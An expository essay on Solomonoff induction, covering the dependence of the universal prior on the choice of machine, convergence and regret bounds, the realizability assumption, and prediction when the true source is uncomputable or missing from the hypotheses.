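The two forecasters agree to four decimal places until the tenth 0, when one of them assigns a fairly high probability to a 1 coming next. If an eleventh 0 arrives instead, it refutes the grue-like program and the forecasters nearly agree again. But we could have put the switch after a thousand 0s, or a billion.

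Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give an arithmetical version. The task is to learn a function on the whole numbers from 0 to 18, given that it sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. What does it do to 0? One candidate is f(x) = x, which gives 0. Another is

g(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

where we keep only the remainder after dividing by 19. This also fits the three observations, since the added product is zero at each of them, but it sends 0 to 9. In all, 19<sup>16</sup> functions fit, and they divide equally among the nineteen possible answers.

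Restricting the choice to a small family of functions doesn't help here. Statisticians often recommend this because a large family can fit almost anything, but f and g belong to families of the same size. f is one of the straight lines and g is one of a family of cubics, and each family has 361 members in this arithmetic. The family of cubics looks contrived, but Ebtekar and colleagues ask what makes it so, given that the situation is formally symmetric.

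### Whether the priors come to agree

Defenders of the theory usually answer that these differences disappear as data accumulate. They rely on a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. Let P and Q be probability distributions over infinite sequences, and suppose that Q gives positive probability to every event that P does. Then, with P-probability 1, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event, conditional on the first n bits, tends to zero as n grows. An event can concern the next bit, the next thousand bits or anything else about the rest of the sequence.

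Any two Solomonoff priors dominate each other, so the theorem's condition holds in both directions. Each forecaster is therefore certain that the other's forecasts will merge with their own. Neth calls this the *convergence reply* and states it for normalized priors because the theorem is harder to interpret for semimeasures.

On any data, a forecaster using V can never fall behind one using U by more than ℓ(t) bits of total logarithmic loss, where ℓ(t) is the length of the translator. If the translator is 1,000 bits long, the average shortfall over a million forecasts is at most a thousandth of a bit. But the whole shortfall can come early. A total of 1,000 bits allows about a hundred forecasts in which the forecaster using V gives a probability of only 1/1,000 to the bit that arrives, while the one using U is certain of it.

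The theorem has exceptions, because an event with probability zero can still happen. According to Sterkenburg, every pair of Solomonoff predictors has some sequences on which their forecasts never converge. These sequences are all uncomputable, since both predictors eventually learn every computable one. This seems a minor limitation, and Neth notes that Bayesian convergence theorems generally share it.

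The short run is a bigger problem. No finite number of observations guarantees that all Solomonoff priors have merged, because for any number there is a machine whose switch comes just afterwards. As Neth says, we still have no argument for expecting the next emerald to be green after a finite number of green ones. He adds that even long-run agreement can fail when computable approximations replace the priors.

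One response is to claim less for the theory. *Realism about the external world* (2026) counts as the theory's predictions only those that hold on every universal machine. For example, after n 1s and no 0s, the probability of another 1 approaches 1 as n grows. This position is consistent, and it matches how mathematicians in the field choose their theorems. But the theory then makes no forecast about what follows any particular finite string, because whatever the data so far, one universal machine gives high probability to a 0 and another gives high probability to a 1.

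### Looking for a neutral machine

The gruesome machines would not matter if some universal machine were the natural one to use. Rathmanner and Hutter regard them as a philosophical nuisance that arises only in contrived examples. To build a machine that prints a long, patternless string from one bit, a designer must already know the string. They propose that a machine is natural if a short program on an agreed reference machine can interpret its programs. A programming language with such a string hidden inside it fails this test, because its interpreter has to contain the string and so can't be short.

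The test excludes the machine that prints s. But as Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge, there is no agreed reference machine, and choosing the most natural one would be circular. A gruesome machine is also harder to exclude than one with a million hidden bits, because "ten 0s, then 1s" has a very short description in any ordinary language. A test that allows short interpreters would probably allow the gruesome machine.

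The other suggestion is to put everything we already know in front of the new data. The forecaster then predicts the continuation of a very long string, and ordinary machines should nearly agree by the time the new data starts. This is a good practical answer for programming languages that people designed for other purposes, since the translators between them are short compared with all of recorded science. It doesn't help against a machine whose switch comes after the record ends, so it still depends on excluding unnatural machines.

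Solomonoff spent a long time looking for an objective way to choose the machine. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, quotes him as having felt that dependence on the machine was "a serious flaw in the concept". Solomonoff later accepted the choice as subjective and saw it as a way to include prior information. By 1952, Carnap had similarly replaced his single measure of how strongly evidence supports a conclusion with an infinite family of measures from which the user picks one. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to define a version of the prior that does not depend on the machine, but concluded that neither his approach nor any similar one could remove the dependence completely.

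Another idea is to avoid the choice by averaging over all the machines. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, works out what happens. He gives each universal machine U<sub>i</sub> a weight H(U<sub>i</sub>) and defines

P<sub>H</sub>(x) = H(U<sub>1</sub>) M<sub>U₁</sub>(x) + H(U<sub>2</sub>) M<sub>U₂</sub>(x) + …

The weights form a *hyperprior*, a prior over priors. No program can recognize every universal machine, but Young shows that the list doesn't need to exclude non-universal machines, because adding them leaves the class of possible averages unchanged.

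His main theorem is that these averages are exactly the Solomonoff priors. One direction is easy to see. Each Solomonoff prior is a weighted average of all the hypotheses on the list, and averaging such priors gives another weighted average of the same hypotheses, so the result is the Solomonoff prior of some single machine.

For the other direction, take any Solomonoff prior M and any average A over all the machines. A is itself one of the hypotheses in M's mixture, so we can remove a small part of it, of weight δ, and rescale what remains:

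M′ = (M − δA) ÷ (1 − δ)

If δ is less than A's weight in M, every hypothesis still has positive weight in M′, so M′ is also a Solomonoff prior. Rearranging gives M = (1 − δ)M′ + δA, which is an average over all the machines with nearly all the weight on the one corresponding to M′.

Averaging over universal machines therefore doesn't exclude any machine's prior. Even a gruesome machine's prior is an average over every universal machine, with most of the weight on another machine much like it. Equal weights would avoid favouritism, but infinitely many machines can't all have equal weight, just as infinitely many hypotheses can't. Young accepts that his method depends on the hyperprior just as Solomonoff's depends on the machine.

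He designed it for a different purpose, learning from a collection of separate sequences. Joining the sequences end to end would add information that the collection did not contain, such as an order. With a hyperprior, each sequence instead shifts weight towards the machines that predicted it well. If the machine that generates the data starts with a weight of 1/1,024, the forecaster's total excess loss is at most ten bits, however many sequences there are, so the average excess per sequence tends to zero. The reweighted average is again the prior of a single universal machine, so learning from earlier data here amounts to changing machines. This fits Solomonoff's later view that prior information belongs in the machine.

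### Does the theory justify Occam's razor?

Occam's razor can be a piece of practical advice, since simple hypotheses are easier to work with. It can also make a stronger claim, that preferring simple hypotheses tends to lead us to the truth. Writers on Solomonoff induction often suggest that the theory proves the stronger claim. Sterkenburg finds the suggestion in the standard textbook, by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, and sets out the argument behind it:

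1. Solomonoff's predictors have a distinctive preference for simplicity.
2. Solomonoff's predictors are reliable in essentially every case.
3. Therefore, predictors that prefer simplicity are reliable in essentially every case.

The first premise equates simplicity with compressibility. Shorter programs get more weight, so the predictor favours whichever of x0 and x1 is more compressible. The second premise rests on a theorem, published by Solomonoff in 1978, that bounds the predictor's total expected error. This bound implies that the predictor's forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. "In essentially every case" means every case in which the source of the data is *effective*, Sterkenburg's term for a source whose probabilities a program can approximate from below.

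Sterkenburg objects that "we got out what we put in, after all." Wood and colleagues proved that Solomonoff's predictors are exactly the Bayesian mixtures over all effective hypotheses, so the first premise is equivalent to saying that these predictors assume the source is effective. The second premise states that they are reliable if the source is effective. The conclusion is then that predictors which assume an effective source are reliable when that assumption is true.

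The same thing happens with any countable list of hypotheses, because the proof requires only that the true hypothesis have positive weight. The forecaster who considered only "every bit is 1" and a fair coin is also reliable if one of the two is true, and nobody would take this as evidence for a general principle about simplicity.

The first premise also has a problem. Suppose the mixture's weights strongly favour hypotheses whose shortest Python programs are long. If every hypothesis keeps some weight and a program can calculate the weights, the mixture is still the Solomonoff prior of some universal machine, and it satisfies the 1978 theorem as well as any other such prior. If this predictor also "prefers simplicity", the phrase does little to distinguish one predictor from another. Sterkenburg concludes that the notion could apply meaningfully only to infinite sequences, where it means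 that some effective hypothesis keeps fitting the data.

In his 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg traces the predictors' reliability to dominance rather than to short descriptions, and he also asks what practical advice could follow. Any computable predictor can be turned into a code in which each string's codeword has a length of about −log<sub>2</sub> of the probability that the predictor gives the string. The predictor therefore favours strings with short codewords. Advice to prefer simplicity rules nothing out until somebody specifies the code, and specifying it means choosing which patterns to expect.

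This seems decisive against the argument in its three-step form. Simple hypotheses may still be more likely to be true than complicated ones, but these theorems don't settle whether they are. A preference for short programs can still speed up learning. In Solomonoff's theorem the limit on total error is −log<sub>2</sub> of the weight of the true source, so a source with a weight of 2<sup>−10</sup> has a limit of ten bits and one with a weight of 2<sup>−1,000</sup> has a limit of a thousand. Someone who favours short programs therefore does well early on if the true source has a short program on their machine, which depends on what the world is like.

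### What is within reach

Besides citing the theorem, Rathmanner and Hutter regard the preference for simplicity as common sense, and as something people could not function without. If a watch shows one o'clock, it might be two hours slow, or a friend might have moved the hands forward as a joke, but we ignore such stories unless we have some reason to believe them. This fairly describes how people reason, and it supports preferring what seems simple to us, but it does not answer Goodman's question of why the things that seem simple to us should be the ones that continue.

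Ebtekar and colleagues, including Hutter, concede more in a 2026 paper. They cite both Neth and Sterkenburg, and accept that any prior can be read as a preference for simplicity and that a universal prior can distribute its probability arbitrarily over the strings of any given finite length. But they do not conclude that we should just pick whichever assumptions have worked in the past. Predicting which assumptions will work on the next problem from how they did on earlier ones is another problem of induction, so the argument about functions that fit the data also applies to the choice of assumptions.

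They illustrate this with an imaginary population of creatures, each born with a fixed function that maps every whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. Each day presents one number, and only the creatures whose function returns it unchanged survive. After 4, 8 and 11 have come up, all the survivors handle those three correctly. If the original population contained every function in equal proportions, the survivors do no better than chance when a new number comes up on the fourth day. Selection can help them with a new number only if some functions were more common than others to begin with.

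Ebtekar and colleagues propose replacing simplicity with *accessibility*, which they measure by the length of the shortest message that identifies a piece of information, given everything the reasoner already has. Writing out the text of *Hamlet* takes a long message, but a compressed file is enough for someone with the software to open it, and three words are enough for someone who has memorized the play. They call everything a reasoner has its *information vantage point*, and represent it as a universal machine with access to all of that information. Solomonoff induction on this machine favours hypotheses that are more accessible to the reasoner.

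Their central theorem concerns regret, which is how much more the relativized predictor has lost in total than some rival. The regret is limited by how much information the rival's code contains about the data, beyond what was available from the vantage point. For example, a rival with next year's sports results written into its program will predict them much better than the relativized predictor because it already has the answers.

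This is a better defence than the argument from simplicity because it doesn't need a neutral machine, but it also changes what the theory guarantees. If the next emerald is blue, a forecaster who expected blue did better than we did, and under the theorem their advantage counts as information about emeralds that we lacked. Before we look, though, the theorem gives us no reason to think that we have the relevant information and they don't. A reasoner whose language made "grue" simpler to express than "green" could cite the same theorem in favour of blue.

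Ebtekar and colleagues suggest why real vantage points are not like that. Molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing devices, so the functions early life tried were probably ones that simple circuits can compute. That may well explain why creatures like us find "green" easier than "grue". But by their own argument about past experience, the explanation cannot justify the preference, because we used that same preference to learn about chemistry and evolution.

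## Why the guarantee needs the truth to be on the list

Every Solomonoff prior, even one from a gruesome machine, has a guarantee that follows from dominance in a few lines. Part of the guarantee holds for any data. The better-known part, that the forecasts converge to the true probabilities, holds only if the process generating the data is on the list of hypotheses.

### From dominance to a limit on losses

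Let ν be any hypothesis on the list and w its weight. Since M is a mixture that includes ν, it dominates ν:

M(x) ≥ w × ν(x) for every string x

Adding up logarithmic losses amounts to multiplying the probabilities that the forecaster gave to the bits that arrived, and their product is the probability of the whole string. So a forecaster using M loses −log<sub>2</sub> M(x) in total, and one using ν loses −log<sub>2</sub> ν(x). The regret is the difference between the two:

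regret = log<sub>2</sub> (ν(x) ÷ M(x)) ≤ −log<sub>2</sub> w

Nothing in this proof depends on where the data came from. The string could be random, perfectly regular or the work of an enemy.

Bayes' rule explains the size of the limit. After the data x, the probability of ν is w × ν(x) ÷ M(x), so it doubles whenever the regret grows by one bit. It starts at w and would reach 1 after −log<sub>2</sub> w doublings. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the regret cannot exceed −log<sub>2</sub> w bits. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the hypotheses as experts and the weights as trust. A forecaster who keeps losing to one expert trusts that expert more, and ends up copying the expert's forecasts before the regret can pass the limit.

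The forecaster who gave "every bit is 1" a prior of 1/10 shows this on a small scale. After 1111, that hypothesis has a probability of 0.64, 6.4 times its prior. Since log<sub>2</sub> 6.4 is about 2.7, the forecaster has lost 2.7 bits more than the hypothesis has. The limit on this excess is log<sub>2</sub> 10, or about 3.3 bits.

Now suppose that a 100-bit program prints the data. The program gives every bit that arrives a probability of 1 and loses nothing, so the regret is the forecaster's entire loss. The program's weight is 2<sup>−100</sup>, so that loss never exceeds 100 bits, however long the sequence runs. Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, turns this into a count of mistakes. A forecaster who gives the actual next bit a probability of 1/2 or less loses at least one bit in that round, so this can happen at most 100 times,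 ever. The same division works for stricter standards:

| Probability given to the actual bit | Least possible loss in that round | Most rounds in which this can happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 or less | 1 bit | 100 |
| 0.9 or less | 0.152 bits | 657 |
| 0.99 or less | 0.0145 bits | 6,896 |

No better limit is possible in general. For example, a list could contain eight sequences, one for each choice of the first three bits, all continuing with 0s forever and each with a weight of 1/8. The forecaster has to give each of the first three bits a probability of 1/2, so its total log loss is 3 bits, which is exactly −log<sub>2</sub> 1/8.

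The limit on the total doesn't guarantee a good forecast in any particular round. In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, Hutter (2007) considers an unbroken run of 1s, which could stand for sunrises. After n of them, M gives a 0 a probability of about 2<sup>−K(n)</sup>, up to a constant factor, where K(n) is the length of the shortest program that prints n. M therefore gives a higher probability to the sun failing to rise on day 2<sup>20</sup> than on a comparable day whose number has no short description. Hutter admits that this looks odd. The limit does keep such spikes from being too large too often.

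The limit can also be far too high. In another of Hutter's examples, each observation is a whole picture, and the same picture comes up every time. If the picture takes a million bits to describe, the total limit allows about a million mistakes, although anyone would expect the same picture again after seeing it a few times. A second theorem bounds *future* errors by the number of bits needed to describe the source to someone who already has the data, plus a small term that depends on the number of observations. Once the picture has appeared, the source can be described very briefly as "the same again", so this bound is much lower.

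### Solomonoff's convergence theorem

If the source is random, no forecaster can avoid losses. A fair coin costs everyone who forecasts it correctly one bit per toss. The best anyone can do is to match the source's own probabilities, and Solomonoff's 1978 theorem says how closely M does so. Let the source be a computable measure with weight w in the prior. In each round, take the difference between the forecaster's probability of a 1 and the source's, and square it. Solomonoff, in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, restates the result as

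expected total of the squared differences < −½ ln w

where ln is the natural logarithm. The right-hand side is about ½ K ln 2, or 0.35K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the source. For a 100-bit source the limit is about 34.7, and it covers infinitely many rounds. (Hutter's version has a limit twice as large because he adds up the squared differences for both 0 and 1.) Solomonoff proved the theorem for the normalized prior, and Gács later extended it to M itself, with a larger constant.

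The proof starts from the regret limit. The regret relative to the source, measured with natural logarithms, is at most −ln w on every string, so its average over the strings the source might produce is too. The expected regret in a single round is at least twice the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability. For example, if the true probability is 0.5 and the forecast is 0.7, the expected regret is 0.087 and twice the squared difference is 0.08. Summing over all rounds shows that twice the expected total of the squared differences is at most −ln w, and halving both sides gives the theorem.

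Infinitely many squared differences can have a finite total only if they shrink towards zero, so the forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. A forecast that is off by at least 0.1 adds at least 0.01 to the total, so with a 100-bit source the expected number of forecasts that far off is below 3,466. The squared errors also cannot stay above any fixed multiple of 1/n, where n is the number of bits seen, though an isolated large error can still come late, as the sunrise example shows. Solomonoff puts this more loosely, saying that the errors must fall faster than 1/n.

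In a forum discussion under the post *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction*, one participant imagines offering the forecaster endless bets on a fair coin, each gaining 1 point for heads and losing 1.000001 points for tails, and suspects that it would accept infinitely many of them. The theorem rules that out with probability 1. Accepting makes sense only if the forecast for heads is above 0.50000025, and every such forecast adds at least a fixed amount to a total error that the theorem shows is finite. But that amount is so small that, if the fair coin has a weight of 2<sup>−10</sup>, the theorem still allows about 55 trillion bad bets on average.

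The bound is more reassuring for ordinary guessing. Suppose someone knows a 100-bit source exactly, always guesses the likelier bit, and can expect a million wrong guesses over some long stretch. By one of Hutter's theorems, a person guessing from M over the same stretch can expect at most about 16,700 more.

### What realizability assumes

The two limits look alike, but w means something different in each. In the regret limit it is the weight of whichever rival we choose for comparison, while in the convergence theorem it is the weight of the process that generates the data. If that process has zero weight, −ln w is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing.

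*Realizability* is the assumption that the true environment has positive prior weight, or in Demski and Garrabrant's words, "at least some probability in the prior". Bayes' rule cannot raise a prior of zero. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that we could just as well remove a zero-weight hypothesis from the list. So "the forecasts converge to the truth" means that if a hypothesis with positive weight generates the data, the forecasts approach that hypothesis's probabilities.

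Suppose the forecaster who considers only "every bit is 1" and a fair coin sees the sequence 010101… The first 0 refutes "every bit is 1", so the fair coin's probability rises to 1 and the forecast stays at 1/2 forever. The regret limit holds throughout, since the forecaster has lost only 0.15 bits more than the fair-coin hypothesis. The forecaster's list didn't include a program that predicts the alternation, which would have lost nothing.

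Even with realizability, the theorem covers only forecasts, and the forecaster may never identify the source. If the data are coin tosses, programs that happen to contain all the tosses so far keep fitting the data, alongside the short program that treats each toss as random. This doesn't matter for prediction, because the programs that contain the tosses predict different next tosses, and their forecasts average out to about 1/2.

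The match doesn't have to be exact either, as Hutter shows. If the expected total loss of some hypothesis on the list never exceeds that of the true source by more than c bits, then the limit on the forecaster's expected excess loss rises by only c bits.

Game theorists call a similar assumption a *grain of truth* and trace it to a 1993 paper by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. Each player has to give positive probability to what the other players will actually do. Demski and Garrabrant regard this as the same property as realizability, but much harder to ensure. Realizability may be false in an ordinary prediction problem, but we can assume it without contradiction, whereas in a game the assumption may be contradictory because the players respond to one another's predictions. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping a road that is still under construction, when the builders will see the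 map and build the road to prove it wrong, so no map can be accurate. The set-up of Solomonoff induction avoids the problem because the forecasts don't affect the source.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study artificial agents that learn to predict each other. They say a hypothesis space has a grain of truth when it contains the true joint behaviour of an agent and its surroundings. Ordinary programs cannot provide this, because two programs that predict each other by running each other never finish. Meulemans and colleagues therefore let programs consult a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including those that consult it, and answers at random wherever a definite answer would lead to a contradiction.

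The statisticians José Bernardo and Adrian Smith introduced the terms *M-closed*, for problems where the true model is among the candidates, and *M-open*, for problems where it is not. (Their M stands for the set of candidate models, not the Solomonoff prior.) A problem can be M-closed without satisfying realizability. Suppose the candidates are coins of every possible bias from 0 to 1, and the prior is spread evenly over them, as in Laplace's rule of succession. The true coin is among the candidates, but its exact bias has a prior probability of zero because the prior is spread over a continuous range.

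Dominance fails here, but Rathmanner and Hutter explain that the biases close to the true one together have a positive probability and forecast almost as well. The total excess loss then has no upper limit, but it grows by only about half a bit each time the number of tosses doubles, or roughly ten bits over a million tosses, plus a constant. The average excess per toss therefore still tends to zero. Hutter adds that M does as well as Laplace's rule, up to a constant, even if no program can calculate the coin's bias, because Laplace's rule is computable and so is on the list.

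### Why anyone would grant it

Hutter's main argument for realizability is the size of the list. The longer a list is, the weaker the assumption that it contains the true source, and this one contains every process whose probabilities a program can calculate. It includes the digits of π, every coin with a computable bias and every weather simulation anyone could run. In the paper on general loss, he calls the assumption "very weak" because all valid physical theories are computable to any desired precision.

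The guarantee requires the truth to be computable only in a probabilistic sense. *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction* introduces the guarantee by supposing that the observable universe is a big but finite computer with a "true program". A commenter objects that, as far as anyone knows, no finite program generates the output of a quantum random number generator. Another replies that Solomonoff induction needs only the *probabilities* to be computable, which is a weaker requirement than determinism. The reply is correct, since the 1978 theorem covers any computable measure.

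Rathmanner and Hutter note that every hypothesis added to the list takes weight from the others and so raises the limit on errors. For a particular problem, they recommend the smallest list that contains the truth. They defend the enormous list only for universal induction, where they think we can't safely leave out any conceivable hypothesis.

The benefit is that the ideal reasoner never has to add a theory to the list. When Einstein published general relativity, it explained a drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. A Bayesian who had never considered the theory had no prior for it, and it is unclear what prior to give a theory once the evidence is in. Hutter argues that the ideal reasoner doesn't have this problem, because the theory had a prior before anyone thought of it, and that prior depends only on the length of the theory's description. If someone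 makes a theory fit by copying the evidence into it, its description is about as long as the evidence, so its prior is correspondingly small.

Finite data also can never eliminate every hypothesis on the ideal reasoner's list, because for any finite string of bits, however irregular, some program contains the string and prints it. A forecaster who considers only "every bit is 1" and "every bit is 0", by contrast, can run out of hypotheses after two bits.

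### Why it is still an assumption

A program that merely stores the data doesn't help predict the next bit. For each such program that prints the thousand bits and continues with a 0, another of about the same length continues with a 1. Such a program also does no better than a fair coin on the data it contains. Storing an irregular string of that length takes about a thousand bits, so the program's weight is about 2<sup>−1,000</sup>, which is also the probability of producing the string by flipping a fair coin.

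The limit on bad rounds shows how little it helps to have a program that fits only the data so far. If a single 100-bit program prints the whole sequence, there are at most 100 bad rounds. But if, for every n, the shortest program for the first n bits has about n bits, the limit allows about n bad rounds in the first n, which is the worst any forecaster could do. So the fact that finite data cannot refute realizability is a poor argument for it. Realizability requires *one* hypothesis, with a fixed weight, to be right about the entire infinite sequence, and finite data cannot establish that.

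A long record of mistakes wouldn't refute the theorem. Solomonoff says that we normally don't know the length of the program that describes the source, so after 101 bad rounds we learn only that it is longer than 100 bits. He imagines a system that has become good at answering questions about algebra and makes many more errors when it starts receiving questions about linguistics. This is consistent with the theorem, because a source that can answer both kinds of question has a longer description than one that knows only algebra. But it also means that a forecaster can't use the theorem to work out how much learning is still to come.

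Whether some computable process generates our observations is partly a question about physics. The Church–Turing thesis is about what a person can calculate by following rules. Realizability needs something more like the *physical Church–Turing thesis*, the claim that nature is computable. This would rule out, for example, a natural source whose nth bit indicates whether the nth program halts. Finding a non-computable physical system would overturn only the physical version, though Hutter writes that it would overturn the Church–Turing thesis. Even if a crystal emitted the answers to the halting problem, a person with pencil and paper would still be unable to work them out.

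Sterkenburg considers the physical thesis hard to evaluate. The success of computable theories in physics gives it some support, but less than it seems to. Physicists have little use for a theory whose predictions nobody can calculate, so we would expect most of our theories to be computable whether or not nature is. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who remarked in 1985 that nature is not, to his knowledge, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians".

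Sterkenburg, citing Howson, concludes that restricting attention to computable sources is still an inductive assumption, however general. This conclusion seems hard to dispute, since the convergence theorem assumes computability. The assumption is much weaker than those statisticians usually make, and it is reasonable to work with, but the theorem gives no reason to accept it to someone who doubts that nature is computable.

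Defenders can also drop the assumption and rely on the regret limit, which requires only the *rivals* to be on the list. Demski and Garrabrant take this line, saying that a reasoner with the Solomonoff prior need not assume that the world is computable, only that all possible algorithms are. Sterkenburg compares the idea to Hans Reichenbach's twentieth-century defence of induction. Reichenbach accepted that nobody can prove that induction will succeed, and tried to show that it succeeds if any method does. The parallel is imperfect because M is not computable, so it is not one of the methods a person could use. The regret limit is also a weaker guarantee than convergence. It ensures only that the forecaster will do nearly as well as the best hypothesis on the list, which may itself predict badly.

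## When the truth is not on the list

If no program generates the data, the convergence theorem guarantees nothing, but the regret limit still holds.

### Forecasters instead of worlds

This makes sense if we treat hypotheses as experts, as Demski and Garrabrant do. A program on the list can be a method that reads the bits so far and gives a probability for the next one, without describing how the world works. If a weather forecaster follows a fixed method that a 10,000-bit program could carry out, M's total loss never exceeds the forecaster's by more than about 10,000 bits, whatever process produces the weather. The comparison with people depends only on whether their methods of prediction are computable.

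In a world with uncomputable physics, people's brains might use that physics too, giving a forecaster hunches that no program could reproduce. But if we write each hunch into the data just before the bit it concerns, a program can follow the method "trust the hunch", and M will do nearly as well as the forecaster.

Sterkenburg compares M's guarantee with that of Reichenbach's rule, which predicts that observed frequencies will continue and works wherever a stable frequency exists. In the sequence 010101… the frequency of 1s settles at 1/2, so the rule succeeds by its own standard but misses the pattern. M's guarantee covers the pattern too, because a short program predicts every bit of the sequence and M must predict almost as well as that program in the long run.

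### A signal that answers halting questions

Wei Dai's forum post *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* tests the theory on a claim it cannot express. An alien offers us a device and says that it correctly decides every statement in some powerful logic. Tarski proved that such a logic cannot define truth for its own statements. A version of Solomonoff induction based on that logic therefore has no hypothesis on which the alien is right, and gives the claim a probability of zero. A person would think the claim very unlikely but not impossible. Dai argues that any formal theory of induction has a similar gap, and asks whether Solomonoff induction might be good enough in practice anyway.

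For ordinary programs, the simplest case is a signal whose nth bit is 1 if the nth program halts and 0 if it runs forever. No program prints this signal, but M still forecasts it very well because we can work out the first n bits from just two numbers, n and how many of the first n programs halt. We run all n programs in parallel until that many have stopped, and then we know the rest never will.

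For the first million bits, each of the two numbers takes about twenty bits to write down, and marking where they end takes about ten more. So M loses at most about fifty bits over the first million, plus a constant for the instructions, while someone who always forecasts 1/2 loses a million. M therefore gives the actual answer a probability of 1/2 or less at most about fifty times, plus the same constant.

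The program in this argument changes with n, so the limit rises as the signal goes on. M's total loss on the signal never stops growing, because it stays finite only on computable sequences. According to a comment under Dai's post, people who study small Turing machines find that the great majority either clearly halt or clearly run forever, while a few are extremely hard to settle. This makes the low average less surprising.

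The same answers can be encoded in a form that M cannot predict. *Chaitin's constant* is the probability that coin flips fed to a universal prefix-free machine spell out a program that halts. Its first n binary digits are enough to settle the halting problem for every program of up to n bits, so about twenty digits encode the answers to the first million questions. No program can compress these digits by more than a fixed amount, and M predicts them no better than a coin flipper does, apart from a constant.

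Giving zero probability to the hypothesis that the signal answers every halting question correctly would put M at a disadvantage against a forecaster who could work out what that hypothesis predicts. If that forecaster gave it a probability of 1/1,000, they would lose at most ten bits in total and would eventually beat M. But forecasters can't work out those predictions, so even one who believes the alien completely has to wait for the device to answer.

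The missing hypothesis therefore does little harm to forecasts. It could do much more harm when someone has to decide whether to buy the device, or whether to rely on an answer that nobody can check. The regret limit doesn't cover such decisions. One commenter replies to Dai that if physics allowed such a device, we should widen our definition of "computable" to include its output. The wider definition would cover this device, but the alien could then offer a stronger one.

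### A pattern inside patternless data

The signal might also help to predict something else. Suppose that each digit of Chaitin's constant appears as a flash or a pause, and that a lamp then repeats it. M doesn't have to treat the match as a coincidence, even though no program can predict the digits. A program can leave each digit to chance and then copy it to predict the lamp, so it loses one bit on each digit and nothing on the lamp.

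Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) studied sequences like this in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*. The odd-numbered bits are arbitrary, and each even-numbered bit repeats the one before. A person would soon learn to predict the even bits. Whether Solomonoff induction can do so too matters for classification, where the data alternate between, say, a picture of a letter and its name. The name may depend on the picture in a simple way even if no program describes where the pictures come from.

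The regret limit doesn't settle whether M learns the pattern. It ensures only that M's total loss exceeds the copying program's, which is one bit per pair, by at most a constant. But if the odd bits are partly predictable, M might lose only 0.9 bits on each. It could then lose 0.1 bits on every even bit, forever, without exceeding the limit.

Lattimore and colleagues proved that the normalized prior does learn the pattern, a question experts had been unable to settle for six years. Its forecasts for the copied bits approach certainty, whatever the odd-numbered bits are. The theorem covers any pattern for which some program, given the bits so far, always either predicts the next bit or passes, and is right whenever it predicts.

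The proof concerns the programs that print the sequence so far and then get a patterned bit wrong. We can detect when a program makes this mistake and stop it there, so it behaves like a program that prints one definite string and halts. On any infinite sequence, the weight of the programs that print exactly the string so far and halt becomes negligible compared with M, which also counts the programs that print the string and continue. So the wrong bit's share of the probability shrinks to zero.

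M without normalization can fail on the same pattern. Some sequences have infinitely many steps at which nearly all the remaining weight belongs to programs that will never print another bit. If we write every bit of such a sequence twice, M's probability for the repeated bit does not converge to 1, although it stays above some fixed positive value. Most results in the field hold with or without normalization, so this failure was surprising.

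The theorem requires a program that always either predicts or passes, which excludes the halting signal. A program can predict the 1s by running the nth program and predicting 1 if it halts, but if the nth program never halts, the predictor keeps running and never passes. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that their theorem fails for such predictors, but they have not proved it. If the signal instead names only programs that print something, and follows each with the first bit it prints, the normalized prior learns to predict those bits. Lattimore and colleagues also leave open how fast the learning is and whether it extends to partly random patterns.

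### Two wrong coins

A smaller hypothesis space shows more clearly what Bayes' rule does when every hypothesis is false. Suppose a coin is fair, but the forecaster considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 1/3 of the time or 2/3 of the time, and gives each a prior probability of 1/2.

Each head doubles the odds in favour of the 2/3 hypothesis, because it assigns heads twice the probability its rival does, and each tail halves them. After h heads and t tails the odds are 2<sup>h−t</sup> to 1, so their logarithm follows a random walk, moving up or down by one bit with every toss. With probability 1 the walk returns to zero infinitely often, and there is no limit to how far it moves from zero between returns.

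| Tosses | Average lead of heads over tails, or tails over heads | Odds for the leading hypothesis at that lead | Average extra loss compared with always forecasting 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 2<sup>8</sup> to 1 | 5 bits |
| 10,000 | 80 | 2<sup>80</sup> to 1 | 810 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 800 | 2<sup>800</sup> to 1 | 84,600 bits |

After 10,000 tosses, the forecaster has a nearly 98 per cent chance of giving one of the two hypotheses a probability above 0.94. Both are false, and however many tosses it has seen, the forecaster will eventually become just as sure of the other one.

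The forecasts are also *badly calibrated*, meaning their probabilities do not match how often events happen. In rounds where the forecaster gives heads a probability of about 2/3, the coin lands heads half the time.

Before the first toss, the forecaster averaged the two hypotheses and got 1/2, which was correct. Someone who kept that average and ignored the evidence would do better than someone who followed Bayes' rule. The regret limit still holds, since the forecaster's total loss never exceeds that of the better hypothesis by more than one bit. But that hypothesis loses about 0.085 bits per toss more than a fair-coin forecast.

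M has some protection against this. Its list includes the fair coin and, for any two computable forecasters, the forecaster that always takes their average. So M can't fall behind such an average by more than a fixed number of bits, even on data from an uncomputable source. This protects M's forecasts, but its weights may still swing back and forth among hypotheses that predict equally well.

### What accurate forecasts leave out

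Demski and Garrabrant list several other things that can go wrong without realizability, even while the predictive loss stays within its limit. One is that an estimate of an average can be wrong by any amount. Suppose a machine pays £1 on most draws and £100,000 on one draw in a thousand, so the average payout is about £101. A forecaster whose best hypothesis puts the large prize at one draw in 500 estimates the average at about £201, yet loses only about one bit more every 2,250 draws than someone who knows the truth. If the prize were a thousand times larger, the error in the average would be about a thousand times larger too, but the forecasting loss would be the same.

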